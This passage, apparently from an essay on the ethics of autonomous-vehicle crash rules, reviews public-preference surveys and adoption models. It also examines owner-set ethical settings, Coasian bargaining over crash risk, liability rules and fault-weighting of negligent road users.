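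The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally. They preferred pedestrians to passengers only weakly, but even this is evidence against a general wish for occupant priority. Almost half a million visitors gave details such as their age, income and religious views, and none of these characteristics reversed any preference. Countries differed more. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel, 2024), a dissertation that reviews this research, notes that the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster centred on Latin America.

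The visitors were volunteers who had found the website, so they did not represent their countries' populations. The design also forced them to discriminate; if the car had to kill either a man or a woman, for example, they could not answer that sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of this forced choice on 2,352 people from Britain and the United States. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent saved the women. When a different group could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so.

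To check whether people had chosen the equal option because it did not mention killing, Bigman and Gray reworded it for another 843 Americans. The car would now decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender (92.6 per cent), fitness (88.8 per cent) and status (84.7 per cent), but for lawfulness 53.1 per cent wanted the car to spare law-abiding people over lawbreakers. In RUNNERS, a slim majority of this kind would support some protection for the person on the pavement.

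These results are good evidence against weights based on sex or status, but they don't show how much weight an occupant should have. A car can treat men and women equally by giving them the same weight or by flipping a coin between them. In another study of 993 people, 89.9 per cent preferred a car that based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people at risk, to one that also took into account who they were.

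The Moral Machine's scenarios also assumed broken brakes, which removed an option that people may prefer. The survey article *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes research in which participants wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this produced the best result. In TUNNEL, a car programmed this way would hit the child, though the same public might object to that outcome.

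Even an accurate survey cannot establish that a popular rule is right. Krügel collects several versions of this objection: the public's preferences might be racist, surveys count answers without weighing the arguments for them, and attitudes will probably change as people experience the cars. In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues repeat their modest claim that policymakers would benefit from knowing what citizens prefer. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* proposes that a preference should shape policy only if it is widely held, survives screening for bias, and has strong support from several ethical theories. The preference for saving more lives is much more likely to meet these conditions than the preference for saving women.

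### Answering as a passenger or as a pedestrian

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people's answers depend on whom they imagine themselves to be. In their first study, a car had to kill either its one passenger or one pedestrian. They asked each participant to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. They gave half the participants five seconds to answer and the other half thirty. After excluding people who answered too slowly or too quickly for their timing group, they had 609 responses.

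| Condition | Share who sacrificed the pedestrian |
|---|---|
| Imagined being the pedestrian | 22.8 per cent |
| Imagined watching | 30.7 per cent |
| Imagined being the passenger | 32.4 per cent |
| Five seconds to answer | 21.5 per cent |
| Thirty seconds to answer | 36.5 per cent |

Participants were more likely to spare the person they imagined being, but the time limit had a larger effect. About two-thirds of those who imagined being the passenger still chose their own death over the pedestrian's. In another study, Frank and colleagues reversed the default, so that the car would hit a barrier unless it swerved into the pedestrian. This made no significant difference, so the first result was probably not just a preference for making the car act. In a later study, adding a second passenger nearly doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian.

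These answers seem to conflict with the 2015 finding that only 23 per cent approved of sacrificing a passenger to save one pedestrian. The wording may explain some of the difference. Frank and colleagues made people choose between two pictured deaths, whereas Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether the car should sacrifice its passenger, which may make the pedestrian's death seem like the default outcome. If wording can reverse the majority on a one-against-one question, a designer should not use the answers to choose between k = 0.9 and k = 1.5.

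*Autonome Fahrzeuge und moralische Dilemmas* (Mayer, 2022), a German dissertation with seven experiments, also found that people who imagined themselves as passengers or pedestrians leaned towards protecting themselves. But participants favoured the larger group from every perspective, which partly offset this tendency. Mayer tested whether people who offered to sacrifice themselves for a larger group were only trying to look good, and found no sign of it. This makes the moral judgements in such surveys more credible, but it doesn't show whether people would act on them as buyers.

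### Small risks instead of certain deaths

A buyer chooses among risks, and people who would refuse certain death to benefit a stranger may still accept a small risk. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) tested this with a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. On a screen, an autonomous car drove between two other road users, and participants could move it left or right in 99 small steps. Moving it closer to one road user raised the chance of hitting them and lowered the chance of hitting the other. The overall chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle, but any collision would kill everyone involved.

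Participants moved the autonomous car away from the vehicle with more people in it, although the middle was the safest position for anyone riding in the autonomous car. They accepted a higher overall chance of a collision to make the worst one less likely, whether they were observing an empty car or imagining themselves as passengers. For each one-unit rise in the ratio of passengers in the two other cars, observers moved the car about 2.2 steps and imaginary passengers about 1.6, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, 92 per cent of participants correctly identified the middle as the safest position for themselves, so they probably understood that moving the car put them at greater risk.

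*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (Krügel and Uhl, 2025) extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, most participants weighed the severity of a crash as well as its probability. Preferences were very similar across cultures, and no country's participants gave cyclists more protection than their greater vulnerability justified. Krügel and Uhl report that the social dilemma disappeared in all eight countries, and conclude that agreement will be easier to reach on everyday risks than on crashes.

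These are the best reasons to doubt that buyers would reject a harm-minimising car, but they are weaker than they look. The German participants said where the car should drive, not which car they would buy. In 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues also found that people judged self-sacrifice to be moral when they imagined themselves in the car. The dilemma appeared only when the researchers asked about buying. The German participants also accepted only a tiny risk. Someone who would move her car slightly towards a lorry to give a family more room might still want it to protect her in TUNNEL, where swerving adds 0.59 to her risk of death.

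### When a harm-minimising law costs lives

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, the economists Eberhard Feess and Gerd Muehlheusser model the conflict between a good crash rule and wide adoption as a game with three steps:

1. A regulator sets how strongly autonomous cars protect their passengers in an unavoidable crash.
2. Each driver sees this level of protection and decides whether to switch to an autonomous car. Drivers differ in how reluctant they are to switch.
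3. Crashes occur. Autonomous cars have fewer of them, and in those that remain they distribute the harm as the regulator has required.

Once drivers have switched to autonomous cars, the regulator would do best to minimise harm. But drivers who expect this may not switch, and the safer cars can't prevent harm if people don't use them. The regulator therefore looks for what economists call the second-best level of occupant protection, the best level available when it cannot force people to adopt the cars.

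A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. The table gives annual deaths per million cars of each kind.

| Kind of car | Occupants killed | Outsiders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Autonomous, minimises harm | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Autonomous, favours its occupant | 8 | 16 | 24 |

Suppose a million cars would cause 100 deaths a year if people drove them all, 24 if all were autonomous and favoured their occupants, and 20 if all were autonomous and minimised harm. If 60 per cent of drivers would buy an autonomous car that favours its occupants, annual deaths are 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 100 = 54.4. If a law requires harm minimisation and only 30 per cent buy, deaths are 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 100 = 76. The law leads to about 22 more deaths a year because fewer people buy autonomous cars. If everyone bought one under either rule, the law would prevent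 four deaths a year.

Replacing a million human-driven cars with harm-minimising ones saves 80 lives, and replacing them with cars that favour their occupants saves 76. So the law saves lives overall only if at least 95 per cent of the buyers remain, which here means adoption of at least 57 per cent.

Whether it falls that far depends partly on how much drivers care about other people. For a driver who thinks only of herself, switching lowers her annual risk of death by 42 in a million if the car favours her and by 38 in a million if it minimises harm. If adoption is proportional to the benefit drivers see, the law reduces it from 60 to about 54 per cent and causes about two more deaths. A driver who cares as much about outsiders as about herself sees a benefit of 76 in a million without the law and 80 with it. Adoption then rises to 63 per cent, and deaths fall to 49.5. The law leaves the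 number of deaths unchanged when drivers give an outsider's safety about a fifth of the weight they give their own. Stronger concern for others lowers the best level of occupant protection in this version, because drivers need less persuasion to switch.

The German results suggest that many people would exceed one-fifth, at least for small risks. The 2015 purchase intentions suggest that a law might deter far more buyers than the change in their own safety would justify. A government might deter fewer buyers if it explained that change clearly.

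Feess and Muehlheusser find that a larger safety advantage for autonomous cars can either raise or lower the best level of occupant protection. It can favour more protection because each lost buyer then leads to more deaths. With the cars in the table, the law fails if it deters more than a twentieth of buyers. If the cars were four times as deadly, with totals of 80 and 96, the law would be worthwhile unless it deterred four-fifths of them. But greater safety also gives people a reason to buy whatever the crash rule, and if the rule no longer affects their decision, the regulator should minimise harm.

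A regulator could also choose a rule between these two. With k = 1.1, each expected death that the bias prevents among occupants adds at most 1.1 among outsiders. If buyers respond to their own safety at all, a bias this small could increase adoption enough to offset the deaths it adds. A k of 1,000 would also protect occupants in crashes where doing so kills many outsiders. The adoption argument is therefore stronger for a modest weight than for strict priority. Feess and Muehlheusser add that more protection for drivers leads pedestrians and cyclists to take more care.

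### Owner, maker or state

Bonnefon and colleagues say that buyers, the firms that program the car or the government could decide how it handles these dilemmas. Jason Millar, who devised the tunnel problem, wanted the person in the car to decide, as patients do about their end-of-life care. In 2017 the legal scholars Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed an "ethical knob" that would let the user do this. The knob sets k in the formula, and its range runs from favouring other people, through impartiality in the middle, to favouring the passenger. The car would carry out its user's moral choice, and the manufacturer would only have to make that choice possible.

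The knob is easiest to defend at settings between 0 and 1. An owner who travels alone and sets k at 0.5 accepts extra danger for the sake of others, and Millar's comparison with a patient fits her well. An owner who sets it at 6 is mostly deciding about other people's lives. The child in TUNNEL has not agreed to this and cannot change the setting. Even a low setting is harder to justify when the owner's children are in the car.

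*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* suggests that letting buyers choose could save lives by making the cars more popular. With the invented numbers, if 60 per cent of drivers buy a car with a knob and half of them choose harm minimisation, deaths fall to 53.2, compared with 54.4 if every autonomous car favours its occupant. But each owner still has a selfish reason to turn the knob towards herself, so the share choosing harm minimisation might shrink. Many owners would probably never touch the knob, so whoever chose the factory setting would decide for them. Bonnefon and colleagues also ask whether a buyer who knowingly picks a setting is to blame for the harm it causes. If she is, fear of blame might restrain her.

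Carmakers know the most about what their cars can detect and do, and they have to ship some setting, even if it is only to brake in lane. Bonnefon and colleagues note that makers and regulators need consistent rules that neither cause public outrage nor discourage buyers, and that these aims may conflict. A maker will notice lost sales every month, but outrage may come only after a bad crash, so competition is likely to push it to favour its customers. Outsiders would find this difficult to check because technology companies reveal little about how they use behavioural research in their decisions, as Rahwan and colleagues observe.

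The state is the only one of the three that represents both occupants and outsiders, and it can bind every maker at once, as Gogoll and Müller's argument for a single compulsory setting requires. The main practical obstacle is public resistance. In the sixth survey of 2015, even when respondents imagined that only they would die to save ten pedestrians, their average agreement that the government should require such sacrifices was between 36 and 48 on a 100-point scale (95 per cent confidence interval). People may also dislike leaving the decision to software. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* (Dong, You and Li, 2025) reports two experiments, one on sacrificing a pedestrian (254 participants) and one on sacrificing the driver (269). In both, participants preferred to leave the decision to a human driver. Mayer found that people judged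 the same action, with the same results, more justifiable when a human driver performed it.

But an autonomous car has no human driver to make the decision, and if the government declines to regulate, the maker decides. The reluctance is a better argument for light regulation than for none. A law could set a maximum k and let owners choose any lower value. With a maximum of 1.5, every car would swerve in TUNNEL and GROUP, and the law would not have to mention sacrificing passengers. With a maximum of 2, owners could still have their cars stay in lane in TUNNEL but not in GROUP. The government could choose the maximum using what *Goodness behind a wheel* calls a "hybrid" methodology, which combines ordinary people's moral intuitions with expert judgement.

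### Hailing a car instead of buying one

The adoption argument depends on people buying autonomous cars. When Rahwan and colleagues wrote in 2025, nobody could yet buy a fully autonomous car, but Waymo had been running driverless taxis in San Francisco since at least 2024. A robotaxi passenger commits to only one trip. In the invented example, harm minimisation adds 4 in a million to an occupant's annual risk of death, or 8 in a billion per trip at 500 trips a year. Price and waiting time would probably matter much more to the passenger, unless a widely reported crash had frightened her or a rival service promised to put its riders first.

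The operator, which chooses the cars, also has different interests from a private owner. It doesn't ride in them, and it must answer for injuries to outsiders as well as to passengers. Its cars drive empty between trips. When a car is empty, O(a) is zero for every manoeuvre, so even a strict car would drive into the wall in TUNNEL.

Evidence about the safety advantage has also changed. Mayer cites an analysis of early test reports from California, in which autonomous cars had an accident about every 68,000 kilometres and conventional cars about every 805,000. Most of the autonomous cars' accidents happened at low speed, often when a human driver hit them from behind. Waymo's own published data now suggest crash rates well below those of human drivers. If they are right, adopting autonomous cars could save many lives. A low crash rate cannot show that favouring passengers helped to reduce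 crashes, because it does not measure how the cars distribute harm in the crashes that remain.

Robotaxi operators also need permission from people who may never ride in their cars. In August 2023 Waymo and Cruise gained approval to carry paying passengers throughout San Francisco at any hour without a safety driver. Two months later Cruise lost its licence after one of its cars ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres. The car was not choosing between a passenger and a pedestrian, and a different k would not have helped her. But the episode shows that harm to a single outsider can take a whole service off the road. A bias towards the occupant could therefore put a robotaxi operator's licence at risk, even though it may appeal to private buyers.

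## Coasian bargaining over who bears the risk

Coasian bargaining would let the people at risk, rather than owners, manufacturers or legislatures, choose *k* by paying one another to bear the danger. The idea comes from Ronald Coase's work on smoke and straying cattle.

Coase (1960) argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* that protecting one side harms the other. He therefore thought economists had been wrong in usually asking how to restrain the party that causes harm. In TWO CARS, sparing the person in B likewise endangers A's occupant.

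In Coase's example, cattle stray onto a neighbour's unfenced field. Two steers destroy three tons of crops a year and three destroy six, and the crops are worth $1 a ton. If the cattle-raiser must pay for the damage, the third steer costs him $3. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, and he forgoes that money by keeping it. Either way the third steer costs him $3, so he makes the same decision about it under both laws. The law affects only who ends up richer. Coase added that somebody must first define the rights, since people cannot trade a right until they know who holds it.

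Coase's colleague George Stigler, not Coase himself, called this a theorem, in a 1966 textbook. Economists have since produced dozens of versions, many of them inconsistent. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, gives a logically valid version in two parts. First, if people are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the right at the start. An outcome is efficient if no further trade could make one person better off without making another worse off. Second, to guarantee the same outcome whoever holds the right, wealth must also not affect what people would pay for the thing in dispute. Lü (2025), in *The Coase Theorem and Ideal Exchanges*, finds some readings of the theorem false and proves another for idealised exchanges.

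### A bargain in TWO CARS

Suppose everyone values a statistical life at $10 million. For example, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, spending $10 million in total to prevent one expected death. In TWO CARS, taking the shoulder raises the risk of death for A's occupant by 0.04, a loss she values at $400,000. It also removes a 0.20 risk of death for B's occupant, who values that at $2 million.

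If A has the right to hold course, its occupant will give up that right for anything above $400,000, and the person in B will pay anything below $2 million. They can agree on a price in between, and A takes the shoulder. If B has the right to be spared, A's occupant would pay at most $400,000 for permission to hold course, and the person in B would want at least $2 million. They make no deal, so A takes the shoulder and its occupant receives nothing. The table's figures are based on an assumed equal split of the benefit from any trade.

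| Right at the start | What A does | Payment | A's gain over holding course | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A may hold course | Takes the shoulder | B pays A $1.2 million | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| B has the right to be spared | Takes the shoulder | None | −$0.4 million | $2.0 million |

When everyone values risk at the same rate, costless bargaining leads to the harm-minimising manoeuvre in all five cases. It can also compensate the person who bears the danger. Under harm minimisation, the helmeted rider in HELMETS is hit and receives nothing. Under bargaining, if she had the right to be spared, the unhelmeted rider would have to pay her between $3 million and $5 million to accept the collision.

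If people put different dollar values on the same risk, the ratio of those values has the same effect as *k*. Suppose A's occupant values her safety six times as highly as B's occupant values hers. Taking the shoulder then costs A's occupant $2.4 million, which is more than B's occupant will pay, so A holds course, as a car with *k* = 6 would.

### Bids, contracts and imagined bargains

A car's software could bid on behalf of its occupants in the moments before a crash. Engineers have designed similar trading for ordinary traffic, where people compete for time. *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024) describes junctions at which cars request a path as a set of places and times. If several cars want the same slots, each makes one sealed bid, and the winner pays the junction's manager. The manager sets a minimum price, which rises with demand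 and has no ceiling. The losing cars get nothing, so this is an auction rather than a Coasian bargain. Lin and Jabari (2020), in *Pay for intersection priority*, come closer, because in their system the cars that go first pay the cars that wait. Most road users in their simulations did better than under other methods. *Pay to change lanes* (2019) describes a similar system in which cars pay each other for right of way.

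These designs all put a price on delay, so using them in crashes is an extrapolation. Losing a crash auction may kill a car's occupants, not just delay them by a few seconds at a junction. The cars would also have to estimate the risks, exchange offers and commit to a payment while there was still time to steer.

Fleet operators or insurers could avoid the rush by settling terms in advance. *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* notes that all the "drivers" of self-driving cars could meet in one room and negotiate the rules of the road. A commenter in *Utilitarian self-driving cars?* similarly suggested that makers could agree on algorithms that work better for everyone, as standards bodies do. Both were discussing general driving, so extending the idea to payments for crash risk is again an extrapolation, though a smaller one. Two insurers might agree that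 in encounters like TWO CARS the car with the choice will take the shoulder and the other side's insurer will pay $1.2 million. If X's cars did this for Y's six times in a year and Y's did it for X's four times, Y's insurer would owe X's a net $2.4 million. The money would have to reach the people who bore the risk, or the firms would be selling their passengers' safety for their own profit.

If both fleets were in each position equally often, the payments would cancel out, so the cars could cooperate without them. Contracts help when one fleet is in a given position more often, because a rider who is almost always in car A might accept harm minimisation for $1.2 million per encounter but not without payment.

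A car could also carry out a hypothetical bargain, assigning the risk as the parties would have agreed to if they could have talked. Coase made a related suggestion about radio frequencies in 1959. As Medema recounts, he thought that where trading was too costly and regulation was necessary, the regulator should aim for the result a working market would have produced. Applying this to crashes is also an extrapolation from general theory. It would cover people who cannot bid, but it would lose the main attraction of a real bargain, that the person who takes on the danger has agreed to it and is paid. A's occupant might have agreed to take the shoulder for $1.2 million, but under a hypothetical bargain the car could take it without asking or paying her. If the car values every life equally, the hypothetical bargain amounts to harm minimisation.

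### Whether software can make the deal

Coase knew that bargaining always has costs, because people have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect AI agents to lower these costs but also to create new problems, such as congestion and hidden prices.

Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested how well language models bargain. Six models each played a board game against a copy of themselves. Players had to give up a coloured chip for every square on the way to a goal. On some boards only one player needed the other's chips, much as B depends on A in TWO CARS. When promises to help were not binding, players failed to keep an average of 32 per cent of them, either by choice or because they had run out of chips.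 On the boards where only one player needed help, no model achieved a result in which both players did better than they could have done without a deal.

When the players could negotiate a software-enforced contract before playing, their joint score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On the unequal boards, the weaker player's score rose by 68 per cent, while the stronger player's did not change significantly. In Coase's bargain, the side that gives up its right also gains, but these players rarely reached such a bargain.

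The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But these accepted a contract only 86 per cent of the time, even though they could see the whole board and negotiate for up to eight turns before anyone moved. No car would have those conditions in an emergency. If the cars in TWO CARS agreed that often and A held course whenever they failed to agree, the expected deaths per encounter would be about 0.072, compared with 0.05 if A always took the shoulder.

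### People who cannot bid

In TUNNEL, avoiding the collision is worth $9 million to the child and costs the occupant $5.9 million. If they could bargain freely, the car would swerve no matter which of them held the right. But the child has no money or transmitter and does not know there is anything to negotiate. The car therefore hits the child if the occupant has the right to stay in lane, because the child cannot buy that right, and it hits the wall if the child has the right to be spared.

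Coase himself concluded that when a trade would cost more than it would gain, it does not happen, and the initial right determines the outcome. A legislature therefore cannot leave crashes involving pedestrians to the market, because assigning the right amounts to choosing the crash rule. Giving the right to the child is better in TUNNEL. But if the child's risk were only 0.40, the car would still hit the wall, causing a $5.9 million loss to avoid a $4 million one, because the occupant could not buy the child's permission. A public body could bid on pedestrians' behalf at a standard $10 million per life, but it would then be setting the weight given to their lives, as a regulator would.

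Bargaining is harder when groups are involved, even if everyone can bid. In GROUP, each of the five pedestrians would pay up to $6 million, and the occupant would accept anything above $5.9 million. Any one pedestrian could pay the whole price and still gain, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) describes the same problem with a town park. The park would be worth $100 to each of 100,000 citizens, but some would claim it was worth nothing to them in the hope that others would pay. The 1,000 landowners value their plots at $8,000 each, but enough of them may hold out for more than $10,000 to prevent the sale. The park may therefore never be built, even though it is worth $2 million more than the land.

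### Rich and poor bidders

Suppose the person in B can raise only $300,000. A's occupant won't yield for that, so A holds course and leaves the person in B with a 0.20 risk of death. If that person had started with the right to be spared, A would have taken the shoulder. The initial right therefore affects the manoeuvre as well as the payment, which is why Medema's second condition matters. Both outcomes may still count as efficient because, as Calabresi and Melamed explain, efficiency is relative to how a society has distributed its wealth, so efficiency alone is a poor defence of a crash rule.

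Traffic researchers have tried to separate bidding from wealth. *CARMA* (2022) gives every commuter an equal stock of credits, called karma, that nobody can sell and that commuters use to bid for a fast lane. According to the paper, tradable road credits still favour wealthy travellers, who can buy more of them. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) applies the idea to two autonomous cars that meet at a junction without signals. The car that yields gains karma, and the car that goes first spends it. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) argues that everyone has an equal opportunity over time because people can save karma for days when they are in a hurry.

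This works well for junctions, which people cross every day, but much less well for crashes, because few people will be in more than one unavoidable crash and some will not survive the first. With nothing to save their karma for, people would bid all of it. A's occupant would offer as much to avoid a 0.04 risk as B's would to avoid a 0.20 risk, so nobody could tell from the bids who was in greater danger. If people could also spend the same karma on fast lanes, someone who had used hers on commuting would have less protection in a crash.

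People could instead each get the same budget and divide it in advance into bids for different kinds of crash. If everyone bid in proportion to the risk they faced, the car would make the same choices as one that minimises harm.

### Threats

Coase noticed that the cattle-raiser might enlarge his herd just to make the farmer pay him to shrink it again. He thought such tactics were only preliminaries to an agreement and would not affect the size of the herd in the long run. On a road, these tactics could kill someone. Suppose car A could take the shoulder at no risk to its occupant. If she had the right to hold course, she could still refuse to move for less than $1.9 million. The right would even give her a reason to drive at people so that they would pay her to turn away.

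The players in the experiment by Wyse and colleagues used similar leverage. When they negotiated over points instead of squares, players who could reach the goal alone made "take it or leave it" offers that gained them an average of 7.4 points more than they gave up. Reaching the goal was worth 20 points.

Giving B the right to be spared would remove A's leverage, and so would fixing the price in advance at the actual cost of yielding, which is zero here and $400,000 in TWO CARS. A's occupant would then have nothing to gain by creating the danger. But a third party would have to calculate that cost, so the two parties would no longer set the price by bargaining.

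### Whether the right should be for sale

Some people hold that the right not to be killed should not be for sale. Calabresi and Melamed call such a right inalienable and discuss several grounds for forbidding a sale. Other people may be distressed to know that such sales happen, as many are by the thought of someone selling a kidney or selling himself into slavery. The seller may judge her own interests poorly. She may also want protection from choices she would make under pressure, which helps explain why courts refuse to enforce contracts signed under coercion.

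The coercion objection is especially strong against bargaining during a crash. A person negotiating with the car that is about to hit her is under extreme pressure, so even someone who thinks people may accept risk for payment could object to the deal. Agreements made in advance largely avoid this objection. They also resemble higher pay for dangerous work, which most societies allow.

But these risks are much larger than those of ordinary work. A's occupant would accept an extra 0.04 risk of death within a few seconds, far more than almost any job carries in a year, and the occupant in TUNNEL would accept an extra 0.59. The $10 million figure comes from what people pay to avoid tiny risks, and many would refuse a 0.59 risk of death for any sum. A law could permit trade only in small risks, but that would exclude most unavoidable crashes. The law would also need to exclude passengers who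 cannot consent, such as young children.

### Damages as a price

When people cannot bargain over an injury beforehand, the law already sets a price for it afterwards. Calabresi and Melamed distinguish a property rule, under which a person must consent before anyone takes what is hers, from a liability rule, under which someone may take it and pay a price that the state sets. If people had a property right not to be injured by accident, every driver would have to find all possible victims beforehand and buy the right to injure them. Hardly anyone could afford to drive, so courts award damages after the injury instead.

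Damages are a crude price for an injury, because the victim cannot refuse the deal and the court may value her injury at less than she would. If she dies, the money goes to someone else. But liability for damages protects children without requiring them to bid for protection, and it gives a maker that expects to pay a reason to consider their safety when it designs the car.

A legal system must also decide who pays. Calabresi developed the idea of putting the cost on the cheapest cost avoider, the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Calabresi and Hirschoff, in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972), used it in a test for when someone should pay regardless of fault. In TWO CARS, A is the cheapest avoider during the crash, because A can prevent $2 million of harm for $400,000 and B can do nothing. Before the crash, it might be A's maker, which could fit better brakes,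 or a road authority, which could widen the shoulder. When the cheapest avoider is unclear, Calabresi and Melamed would put the cost on whoever could most easily correct a wrong choice by paying the cheapest avoider to prevent the harm. A carmaker fits that description much better than a pedestrian, because it has lawyers and contracts with its suppliers and buyers.

A Cato Institute article proposes making automakers pay for crashes under a single system covering all cars, partly because courts and drivers are poorly equipped to weigh costs against benefits. Galiani and Torrens argue in *Let Coase Give Us a Ride Home* that having a clear liability rule matters more than whether the maker or the owner is liable. If the maker is liable, it adds the cost of insurance to the car's price, and if the owner is liable, she buys the insurance herself. Either way, she sees the true cost before deciding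 to buy. Galiani and Torrens still give some reasons to hold the maker liable, chiefly that its program largely determines how likely a crash is.

Their argument works because the maker and the owner have a contract and can adjust its price. The pedestrian has no contract with either, so a law that moved the cost of injuries from the maker to the pedestrian could change how the car behaves. But in the model in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, strict liability for makers tends to leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all, and a form of strict liability in which the state receives the damages works better.

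### What a profit-seeking firm would program

A firm that must pay damages for injuries might program its cars to minimise what it expects to pay. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, predicts this, drawing on the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid fines and prison. In Casey's example, five teenagers chase a ball into the road, and the car must either hit them or swerve and overturn with its one passenger. If the firm is strictly liable, it pays for every injury, so the car swerves. If the law excuses the firm whenever the victims' own negligence contributed to the crash, it owes the teenagers nothing, so the car hits them.

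The same calculation for GROUP, with damages of $10 million per death, gives these figures:

| Legal rule | Expected cost of staying in lane | Expected cost of swerving | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for every death | $30.1 million | $6.0 million | Swerve |
| The firm owes negligent pedestrians nothing | $0.1 million | $6.0 million | Stay in lane |

In effect, the law sets the weight the car gives to each person's harm. Equal damages for everyone lead to the same choices as harm minimisation, and a defence based on the victims' negligence reduces their weight to zero. Where courts base damages partly on lost earnings, a cost-minimising car would favour high earners, so wealth would again influence who gets hurt.

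Casey supports the prediction with the example of Tesla's Autopilot, whose speed closely follows the legal limit. A car's speed affects everyone's risk, but nobody expects Tesla to work out the morally ideal speed for each road. The example shows that a firm will follow a clear legal standard, but it is weaker evidence that a firm would calculate the damages for each possible victim in a crash. Casey acknowledges complications such as insurance, consumer psychology and bad publicity, but thinks they would make cars' behaviour more nuanced without making it more ethical.

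Some of these complications could change the verdict in GROUP. A robotaxi operator could lose its licence for hitting five pedestrians, even if it owed them no damages. A firm that wrote down a price for each victim might also have to pay more than one that simply programmed its cars to brake. *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (Marchant and Bazzi, 2020) lists a manufacturer's cost-benefit analysis among the factors that make jurors less sympathetic to the manufacturer.

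## Fault-weighting: shifting risk to those who created it

Casey predicts that a firm that owes negligent victims nothing will program its cars as if those victims' lives had no weight. Under fault-weighting, a designer lowers the weight of negligent victims on purpose, because it seems fair that people who create a danger should bear more of it. Anyone responsible for the danger has a weight *f* between 0 and 1, and everyone else keeps a weight of 1.

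In RUNNERS, staying in lane scores 2.40 × f and swerving onto the pavement scores 0.80, so the car stays in its lane only if f is below one third. A designer who thought recklessness halved a person's claim to protection would set f at one half, and the car would still swerve and hit the person on the pavement.

As with a finite weight for bystanders, enough runners can outweigh the discount. With f = 0.3, the car would hit the person on the pavement to avoid four runners, but not to avoid three. Only f = 0 would spare her regardless of the number of runners, but the car would then have no reason to brake for a reckless runner if braking might give its occupant a stiff neck.

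The discount can also change the verdict in the other cases, if the car treats someone in them as responsible.

| Case | Person treated as responsible | Verdict changes if f is below | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUNNEL | The child | 0.66 | Stays in lane |
| GROUP | The five pedestrians | 0.20 | Stays in lane |
| TWO CARS | The person in B | 0.20 | Holds course |
| HELMETS | The unhelmeted rider | 0.60 | Hits the unhelmeted rider |
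| RUNNERS | The three runners | 0.33 | Stays in lane |

The threshold is highest in TUNNEL, where even a mild discount would make the car hit the child. Deciding who counts as responsible therefore matters at least as much as choosing the size of the discount.

### Cause, fault and liability to harm

A person can be at fault for a danger in a causal, legal or moral sense. She is a cause of it if it would not have arisen without her, which is true of both the child and the occupant in TUNNEL. She is legally at fault if she broke a rule, such as by crossing on a red light. She is morally responsible if, roughly, she could have foreseen the danger and avoided it. In Kauppinen's case Pushers, two people shove a third into the path of a car over a perceived insult. The third person's presence in the road creates the driver's dilemma, but the pushers are morally responsible for it. Kauppinen thinks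 the driver should steer towards the two pushers if she can, although that endangers more people.

His account uses the idea of liability to harm, from the philosophy of self-defence. A person who is liable to harm has, by her own actions, lost her right not to be harmed in a certain way, so harming her in that way does not wrong her. If three robbers are trying to kill an innocent woman for her wallet, it is permissible to kill all three if nothing less will save her. This is true even if they would later have become upright citizens.

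Liability differs from desert, because a person can deserve harm as a kind of penalty even if it protects no one, whereas liability matters only when harm must fall on somebody. Liability also does not require blame. The philosopher Jeff McMahan imagines a careful driver whose well-maintained car goes out of control through freak circumstances and veers towards a pedestrian. Nobody thinks the driver deserves criticism, but McMahan holds that the pedestrian may kill him to save herself, because he voluntarily did something that imposes risks on others.

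On McMahan's view, a man pushed off a cliff is not liable to harm, even if he is about to land on someone, because he did not act voluntarily. A woman who turns on her bathroom light without knowing that a terrorist has wired the switch to a bomb is not liable either. Judith Thomson's account of self-defence is harsher, since a person can be liable without being responsible for the threat at all.

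Liability also comes in degrees, and the careful driver's is low. Suppose the pedestrian could save herself either by killing him or by sending his car into a tree, in which case he would lose a leg and she would lose a finger. Kauppinen thinks she should send the car into the tree. A weight between 0 and 1 is a natural way to represent such degrees, although Kauppinen doesn't propose one.

### Reckless runners and lost ones

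RUNNERS has the same structure as Kauppinen's case Reckless. Tom, Dick and Harry are racing each other home from a party. They jump over a wall into the path of Ricky's truck, too late for her to brake. She can hit them or steer onto the footpath, where Sven is walking back to work. Kauppinen thinks she must not steer towards Sven.

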